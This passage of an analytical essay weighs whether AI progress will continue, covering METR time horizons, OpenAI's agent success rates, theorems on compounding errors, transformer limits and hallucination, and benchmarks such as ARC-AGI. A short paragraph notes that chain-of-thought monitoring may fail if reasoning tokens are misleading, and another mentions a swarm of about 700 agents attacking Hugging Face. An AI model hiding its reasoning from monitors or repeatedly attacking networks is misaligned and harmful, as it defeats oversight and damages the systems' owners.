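We can put OpenAI's figures on METR's scale by fitting the same logistic curve to them. The rough calculation below treats two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

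| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

AI at OpenAI is improving almost as quickly as on METR's tasks when measured at the 50% threshold, but it has barely improved at the 80% threshold. Both results come from the same four percentages. They differ because the agents became much better at long tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve implies little gain in reliability on short tasks.

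The 80% row is less trustworthy than the 50% row because it concerns tasks far shorter than those used to fit the curve. If agents had done worse on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, passing only 30% rather than 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been longer, at 36 minutes instead of 16. The only way to fix this is to measure success rates on short tasks.

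OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved, which would distort all of its rates. If researchers now assign harder tasks of the same length, the models' ability has grown faster than the success rate. It has grown more slowly if they have learned what agents do well and assign only those tasks. A benchmark avoids this problem by keeping its tasks fixed, but fixing them means leaving out much of what makes the work difficult.

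### Is real work 33 times behind?

Naam calculates from OpenAI's data and a similar set from Google that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 41 times longer for Google (roughly 6 hours) and 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly 9 hours).

Naam raised OpenAI's horizon because some tasks that researchers give to agents are ambiguous or impossible, and agents sometimes fail because of a broken tool. This adjustment favours AI, and removing it would widen the gap. He says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two companies' figures are not quite comparable.

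Naam inferred the benchmark figures of 6 and 9 hours; METR did not measure them. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The last measured value on his chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that value shrinks the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to 15-fold. But Mythos Preview is older than the October agents, so the fairer figure is somewhere in between, and error in the rule of thumb cannot explain most of the gap.

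A better explanation for much of it is that the two sets of hours come from different groups of people. METR's testers were skilled but had never seen the code before. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'.

If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the project, part of the 33-fold gap is a difference of units. Dividing by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of 2-fold to 7-fold. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold and rightly says it can't account for the whole gap. A tenfold correction would still account for most of the gap on a logarithmic scale, since the remaining factor of 3.3 is less than two doublings. But five problems from one organisation are weak evidence for the exact size of the correction.

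The correction weakens the forecasters' case. If METR's 27 hours are an outsider's hours, an employee who knows the code might do the same work in 1.5 to 5.4 hours. That is still impressive, but it is an afternoon's work rather than most of a week's. The employee's time is the more relevant figure for a company deciding whether it can do without its programmers.

The ratio of 33 may also exaggerate the difference in ability. Naam's figures of 9 and 16 minutes both fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length made little difference to AI performance. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a small improvement could suddenly take the agents past 30 minutes.

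But that makes Naam's second finding more puzzling for his opponents. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted, and the rough fit above is consistent with this. A horizon in a flat stretch should move quickly, so either the agents' reliability on short jobs improved very little, or real tasks have their own pattern of difficulty. OpenAI also updated its methods between its reports, and a few months is a short time to establish a growth rate. Still, slow growth would be a much more serious problem for the forecasts than a low starting point.

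Which success-rate threshold matters depends on how hard the work is to check. If a test suite catches every failure, a researcher can use an agent that fails half the time and discard the bad work. But an agent with the same success rate may save no time if an expert has to read everything line by line. AI companies have built a lot of automatic checking, which is one reason to expect their own research to speed up before most other work. The mistakes in OpenAI's apparently finished tasks suggest that this checking is far from complete.

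### What happens if the lines continue

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon grows by a factor of about ten in a year:

27 hours × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 270 hours

That is nearly seven 40-hour weeks. METR counts 167 working hours as a month, so on this path models would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach that horizon between late 2028 and early 2031 if the long-run trend held, and sooner if the faster pace of 2024 continued.

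As with the forecasters' uplift figures, an error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon today were 13.5 hours instead of 27, the date would be one doubling time, or 3.6 months, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would double from nine and a half months to nineteen.

Naam's gap, a factor of 33, is almost exactly five doublings. If AI performance on real work improves at METR's pace, it will reach today's benchmark-based level in 18 months. The benchmark-based level will also have risen by then, so performance on real work would stay 18 months behind. If performance on real work improves more slowly, it will fall further behind every year. The table assumes that the benchmark-based estimate keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

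| Doubling time of OpenAI's 80% horizon | Time to grow 33-fold | Gap after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's pace | 18 months | 33-fold |
| 5 months, the rough fit's pace at 50% success | 25 months | 63-fold |
| 19 months, the rough fit's pace at 80% success | 8 years | Over 200-fold |

If either of the first two rows is right, the forecasters' argument would mostly hold, but with later dates. The third row would undermine it, because a company whose agents are that unreliable would still need people involved in nearly all its work. The data from OpenAI do not yet show which row is right.

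METR's results show that progress on checkable software tasks had not visibly slowed by November 2026. This matters because there were good reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast pace partly to reinforcement learning, which companies could expand very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, and predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a sizable share. That prediction could still prove right, because the period it covers has more than a year left and a trend line through many models reacts slowly when only the newest ones fall below it.

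The curve does not explain why growth should continue. METR does not use release dates to calculate horizons. The exponential appears only when the results are plotted against time, and it would look just as smooth if growth were about to stop. Someone who expects another year of tenfold growth needs a reason from outside the chart, such as planned computing power or the help that AI now gives to AI research. Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that such help would become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it has.

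The trend may not carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to verify. A sceptic can accept every data point on METR's chart and still expect AI to remain poor at choosing research directions. That weakness matters less if the forecasters are right that AI research is mostly checkable.

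METR may also find it hard to keep extending the chart. The timed human attempts for its 2025 suite took about 2,500 hours in total. Testing a 270-hour horizon with just ten tasks of that length, and three people on each, would take 8,100 hours of skilled work. METR would also need tasks that an outsider can complete alone in seven weeks and that a program can then score, and there aren't many of those.

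## What mathematical proofs of limits show

Measurements of how fast AI has improved can't show whether it has to stop improving. Some critics of LLMs think mathematics can, and they cite theorems about compounding errors, what a transformer can compute, false statements, and learning from human data. The algebra is mostly sound. The disputes are nearly always about the assumptions and whether results for idealised models apply to the systems that companies run.

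### Errors that multiply

LeCun argues that long answers must go wrong because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example, in which a model with a 1% error rate per token gets a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

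| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), in which a model with per-step accuracy p can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion to LeCun's from the same algebra. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a benchmark score, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula shows that long tasks are hard for any given model. LeCun's argument for a permanent limit also requires the error rate to stop falling, which the algebra does not imply.

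The formula also assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. As *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out, software around the model could check for an error, go back and try something else. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, and a checker catches 95% of its mistakes, never rejects correct work and makes the model try again after each catch. The chance that a step ends up wrong is then

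0.01 × 0.05 / (1 − 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0005

and the model completes 100 steps about 95% of the time instead of 37%. With a perfect checker, length would stop mattering. A programmer's test suite is sometimes close to that, while someone who writes business strategy has nothing like it.

Voting can replace the checker in some cases. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of all others, and the system made no mistakes.

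If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes selects it with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At p = 99%, a model without voting would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so correction remains practical even for very long tasks.

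This is a clear counterexample to the claim that LLMs must fail on long sequences, but the puzzle is an unusually easy case for voting because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the task divides easily into small steps. Voting also needs the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one, and it fails when the copies share a mistake. The team discarded overlong and badly formatted answers to reduce shared mistakes, but one move still took 18 rounds of voting. If an agent misunderstands what its user wants, every copy will probably vote for the same misunderstanding.

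In other cases the chance of success is lower than pⁿ. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models did no better. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

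Arbuzov and colleagues object that errors are not spread evenly. They say that only about 9% of tokens depend on distant context and that the rest become nearly certain as the text grows. But concentrating the errors doesn't by itself make an answer more likely to succeed. If we concentrate the one error expected in 100 tokens on nine of them, each of the nine fails 11% of the time and the whole answer succeeds 35% of the time, slightly less than if errors were spread evenly. Their objection holds only if the number of context-dependent tokens grows more slowly than the text. They think it does, but they describe their account as a synthesis rather than a derivation, and nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

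### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, and the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). METR's ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

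People seemed to do better than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of METR's 90-minute tasks, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, though he noted that a chart mixing people of different ability would look similar.

The constant rate has not held up well for agents either. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up his hypothesis after a new analysis fitted a more flexible curve:

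chance of success at length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

The scale s stretches the curve. The shape k is 1 when the failure rate is constant and below 1 when the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people.

The assumed failure rate matters most when estimating horizons at high reliability. If a model has a 50% chance of completing a 27-hour task, a constant failure rate implies a 99% chance at about 23 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 implies the same chance at about 84 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's preferred curve, and their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 20. Ord calls such horizons deeply uncertain, which seems right.

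The failure rate may only appear to fall. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. As tasks get longer, the agent fails the hard ones first, so its remaining successes come mostly from the easy ones and the curve flattens, even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone, however precise, cannot show whether the rate really falls within tasks or only appears to because tasks differ in difficulty.

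Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, and tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty, a model is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in a single attempt at a two-hour task. In an older release of METR's data, all five leading models succeeded twice at the shorter task more often than this predicts, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. The newer release is less consistent, because the result depends on whether METR timed people or estimated how long they would take. Zhao also notes an alternative explanation, that difficulty may grow faster than the time people need. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell which explanation is right.

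The trend in horizons would continue under any of these shapes. As Ord pointed out in 2025, if the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon at every success rate doubles every seven months too. The shape affects how long reliable performance lags behind a 50% success rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant throughout a task, and about three years after it with a shape of 0.6. Both figures assume that the two horizons grow equally fast, but OpenAI's data on its own agents give some reason to doubt this.

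### What a transformer can compute

In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, a version of the same model that reasons in writing first, managed more than 100. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, offers an explanation.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it produces each token in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. Some problems need more stages as they get longer. One example is working out where five cups end up after a list of instructions for rearranging them. The model has to combine the rearrangements in order, and a fixed number of layers probably can't do this if the list is long enough. If the model writes down the cups' positions after each instruction, it only has to apply one rearrangement at a time.

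Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much each amount of writing adds.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| In proportion to log n | At most what a computer with very little working memory can solve |
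| In proportion to n | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The gap between the first row and the third depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results are for a slightly idealised transformer, and they show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

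*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested on a small scale whether training can find them. The researchers trained small transformers on a problem much like the cups, with 60 possible outcomes. With a chain of thought, the models solved the problem at every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers erased the chain just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Erasing it also lowered the accuracy of larger reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems.

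The claim that a transformer's fixed depth prevents it from reasoning through many dependent steps is therefore true only of a single pass, not of a model that writes its steps down. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved the minimum number of written steps that a simplified transformer needs for several problems. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the number of steps needed for multiplication grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. This can require a lot of computation, but it doesn't make multiplication impossible.

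In September 2026, Qiao, Yu and colleagues published a stricter result in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that no single transformer whose numbers have fixed precision can do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with a chain of thought. This does not contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, who let the precision increase slowly with the length of the text. Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent built from the same limited transformers, with a memory and simple tools, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

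The negative half of that result is less worrying than it sounds, since a laptop also runs out of memory on a long enough sum, and a person without paper fails much sooner. The positive half gives the forecasters little support, since very simple devices that nobody expects to do research can also carry out any computation in principle.

These results bear on safety in one way. The theorem by He and colleagues implies that a transformer cannot do long chains of dependent reasoning in one pass, so it has to do that reasoning through the tokens it writes, where a monitor might catch a dangerous plan. But the theorem holds even if those tokens are misleading or unreadable to people.

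### Must AI make things up?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate, meaning they will confidently state falsehoods. Xu and colleagues made this claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) has a similar theorem, with a proof short enough to follow without any background.

Every model is a computer program, so we can put models in a numbered list. We also number the questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong infinitely often.

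The proof is valid, but its "correct answers" are constructed so that the models get them wrong, and nobody has shown that questions about medicine or engineering are like this. The proof also applies to every program, whatever its architecture. LeCun's JEPA would hallucinate in this sense, and so would people if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Since people may share this limit, it doesn't show that LLMs will fall short of them. Such theorems would hold even if a model was wrong only once in a trillion answers. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls them existence proofs, which establish that failures must occur but not how many to expect.

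An influential 2024 framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala also defines hallucination in a surprising way. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a fact in this framework is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if that statement is a correct proof of an open problem.

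*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) has a more practical focus. It shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if every training document were true, and its analysis does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction. The paper gives the example of birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a stranger's birthday can't work it out from other people's.

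The model could say that it doesn't know, but the usual way of grading discourages this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average, and honesty is worth zero. If a wrong answer costs three points instead, guessing pays only when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 75%

Developers can therefore reduce guessing by changing the scoring, which suggests that some hallucination in current models comes from incentives rather than a fixed limit.

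Abstaining also avoids the inevitability result. A program that looks up verified answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it wouldn't be very useful. It is harder to build a model that attempts difficult questions and still recognises when it is likely to be wrong, and these theorems don't show how well a model could do that.

Majumdar's own result is more informative because it distinguishes between tasks. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input removes:

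R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. If a prompt rules out two of four equally likely answers, it supplies one of the two bits needed, and the ceiling is one half for any model, whatever its size or design.

The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code, because the input determines what counts as correct. It is lower for a vague software request until somebody clarifies the request. For creative writing it always stays below 1, because readers want different things. The same limit would apply to a human novelist, so it is weak evidence about whether machines can match people.

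The forecasters' case depends mostly on research with checkable results, and Majumdar's framework sets no ceiling on such tasks when they are fully specified. The framework fits somewhat better with METR's finding that models design poor evaluations, because much of what makes an evaluation useful never appears in the instructions. But Majumdar would count most of that as missing context, which a company could supply.

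### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

The most ambitious theorem comes from *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), which claims to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too quickly for any realistic computer.

Their proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does at least slightly better than chance in new situations. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the condition:

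Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement over that rate, which can be very small.

The proof then uses a problem that theorists already regard as intractable. The data is guaranteed to be one of two kinds: either a short program predicts it perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which. If Ingenia had a quick method that worked on any data, she could run it on this data and see whether the result beat chance. That would solve the problem, so she can't have such a method.

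Guerzhoy objects to the words "any data", because human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players' moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and the images people see have regularities too. The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is among the hard patterns, which include the outputs of cryptographic functions that people design to be unpredictable.

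He also shows that the argument leads to false conclusions. Applied to labelled photographs instead of human behaviour, the same steps imply that a machine cannot learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection, but neural networks did that in 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to separate dark images from light ones.

A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so data about people must include patterns that are very hard to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and if the data include the intermediate steps, learning may become much easier. I think his objection succeeds against the published proof. But he grants that nobody has proved that human behaviour is learnable either, and a better proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour that no one has.

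Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no computable model can capture. The argument lacks a necessary premise, that intelligence requires such a model. People cope with weather, markets and each other without one, and a machine might also manage by making rough predictions and correcting them often. Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising benchmark scores, partly because test questions leak into training data. This is a fair complaint about many benchmarks, but such leaks can't explain the proof of an open problem.

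### Why the theorems set no ceiling on danger and no date

If the standard conjectures hold, a bigger transformer will not solve every long problem in a single pass, and no program will answer every question correctly. But to establish a limit on AI's danger, a theorem would have to show that some harm requires an ability AI cannot acquire, and most harms don't require near-perfect performance.

Multiplying probabilities can even favour an attacker who is able to keep trying. If 700 agents, roughly the number in the July attack on Hugging Face, each had an independent 1% chance of breaking into a network, the chance that at least one would succeed is

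1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Real attempts are not independent, and failures may alert the defenders. Still, an agent far too unreliable to run a company's accounts could succeed often enough to do damage.

The impossibility results also apply to safeguards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that a second LLM cannot remove every error of the first, because the same theorem covers both. Christiano expects developers to depend on AI to review AI. If they do, they will have no proof that the reviewer catches every error.

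These theorems can't be used to predict dates, because most of them describe what happens as inputs grow without limit and leave the constants unspecified. A limit could start to matter at 50 steps or at 50 billion. In He and colleagues' experiments, models without a chain of thought failed only once the input was long enough, and deeper models handled longer inputs before failing. The formulas also have no variables for money, chips or research effort. No proof so far contradicts the forecasters. To do so, a proof would have to cover a model together with its harness and show that some necessary part of AI research needs more computation than companies can afford.

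## What observed failures and later successes show

Critics of LLMs rely more on observable failures than on theorems. Studies in 2024 and 2025 reported the best-known failures, and later models have overcome most of them, sometimes within months.

### School problems with a useless fact added

In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether LLMs reason through school word problems or recall similar ones. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 questions from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Since the logic stayed the same, a model that understood a question should have done equally well on every version. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers hurt them more than changing the names. But the effect was tiny for the strongest models, with GPT-4o losing less than one percentage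 point.

The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell far more. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. On questions like this, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.5 for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned in writing before it answered.

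Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. That is a fair reading of the kiwi result, but it doesn't show that transformers must behave this way. o1-preview was also a language model, and different training had roughly halved the loss in accuracy. The study also had no human comparison group, and pupils who have learned that every number in a school problem matters might subtract the small kiwis too.

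School arithmetic is no longer a useful test of the leading models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), drew even more attention. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger. These included the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat and nobody may be left with someone else's partner unless their own partner is there too. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

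Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model wrote less reasoning, even though it had plenty of its token budget left. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues described this as a fundamental limit on how current reasoning models scale.

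*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet the study counted failures on those puzzles against the models. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves run into output limits. When he asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

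The point about River Crossing is right. The point about output limits is weaker, because at Lawsen's figure of 10 tokens per move, the full answer for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. He acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit and suggested that they chose to stop early. His program test is also inconclusive. Solving the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model can reproduce a memorized program and still make mistakes when it has to carry out the moves.

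*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests and attributed the earlier failures partly to the models and partly to the test design. In Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when the researchers let them work in stages, so they did have a weakness in carrying out long procedures. But when the River Crossing tests included only solvable puzzles, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

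The weakness didn't last long. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. Their task was different, but the Tower of Hanoi needs about that many steps with 11 disks. Meyerson and colleagues used voting to get a small model through 20 disks without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues had found a real limit in five models from early 2025, but results from five models weren't enough to show that the limit was "fundamental".

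### Chollet's test of learning

François Chollet thinks intelligence should be judged by how efficiently a system learns something new rather than by its skill, because developers can make a system skilled at nearly anything by giving it enough data and practice. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. He thought LLMs were such a poor route to this that in 2024 he said OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisits in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

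The first two versions of his ARC-AGI test, from 2019 and 2025, use coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden rule changed them, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The third version came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it.

As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the third version scores each level by the number of actions the player needs:

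score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, so the standard is high. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than that player would score only 63%.

| Version | First scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o: 5% in 2024 | o3: 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with much more computing power; Claude Opus 5: 97.5% in July 2026 |
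| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Single digits | Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% in December 2025; Claude Opus 5: 90.4% in July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026), standard setup | At most 0.37% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% and Claude Opus 5: 30.2% in July 2026; GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% in September; Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% in December |

In May 2026 the foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Opus had identified by its sixth move that one control rotated a container and another poured paint, but never found a way to use them together to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 misidentified an unfamiliar game as *Breakout* because it seemed to have bricks and a paddle. This error resembles subtracting the small kiwis, since a superficial cue set off a familiar routine in both cases.

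The models had failed to form a world model and had generalised from the wrong features, both clear examples of the weaknesses LeCun and Marcus describe. Yet by September GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. Marcus can fairly point out that these are symbols, but the model came up with the notation itself.

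The result is also in tension with a definition LeCun gave in May. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports his view that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, though Astra may have had relevant training.

### How much of the improvement was learning?

The early failure on ARC-AGI-3 came partly from the foundation's standard test software, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. This would handicap a person too. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material. OpenAI calls this a tripling, so it probably isn't comparing the result with the official 7.8%. Chollet accepted settings like these because any customer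 can use them, but he objects to software written specially for the benchmark.

The gap between company settings and the standard setup remained large in later models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its own company's settings and 62.7% on the standard setup. In the December results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Whether an LLM can learn a new game may therefore depend heavily on the setup, even when the weights are the same.

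Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, argued that AI reasoning was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reason well only about what their training covered. Astra's score might refute that claim, or Astra's training might have covered this kind of game.

Some evidence supports the second possibility, although it concerns a different model. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before making a move, but when another game combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

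ARC-AGI-2 raises a similar doubt. In this year's competition, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) notes that the system ran on open-source AI without internet access, so it couldn't look up the answers. But Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The best commercial model had scored 37.6% a year earlier, according to ARC Prize (2025). The two scores may not be strictly comparable, but it seems a small network can get quite far by practising this type of puzzle.

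That makes the scores less impressive by Chollet's own standard, because he set out to exclude skill gained from practice. His efficiency measure also counts only actions in the game. It excludes the computing for Astra's best run, which cost about $19,000, and the text that run drew on, which was more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Even so, models have taken less time to get most of each new version right. The first took about five years. The second took less than a year, with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 54% in December 2025, by ARC Prize's figures. The third took less than six months with the companies' own settings. If companies can train a model for any new kind of puzzle in half a year, the practical limit would be short-lived, even if critics are right that the model doesn't generalise as people do.

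### Three famous problems

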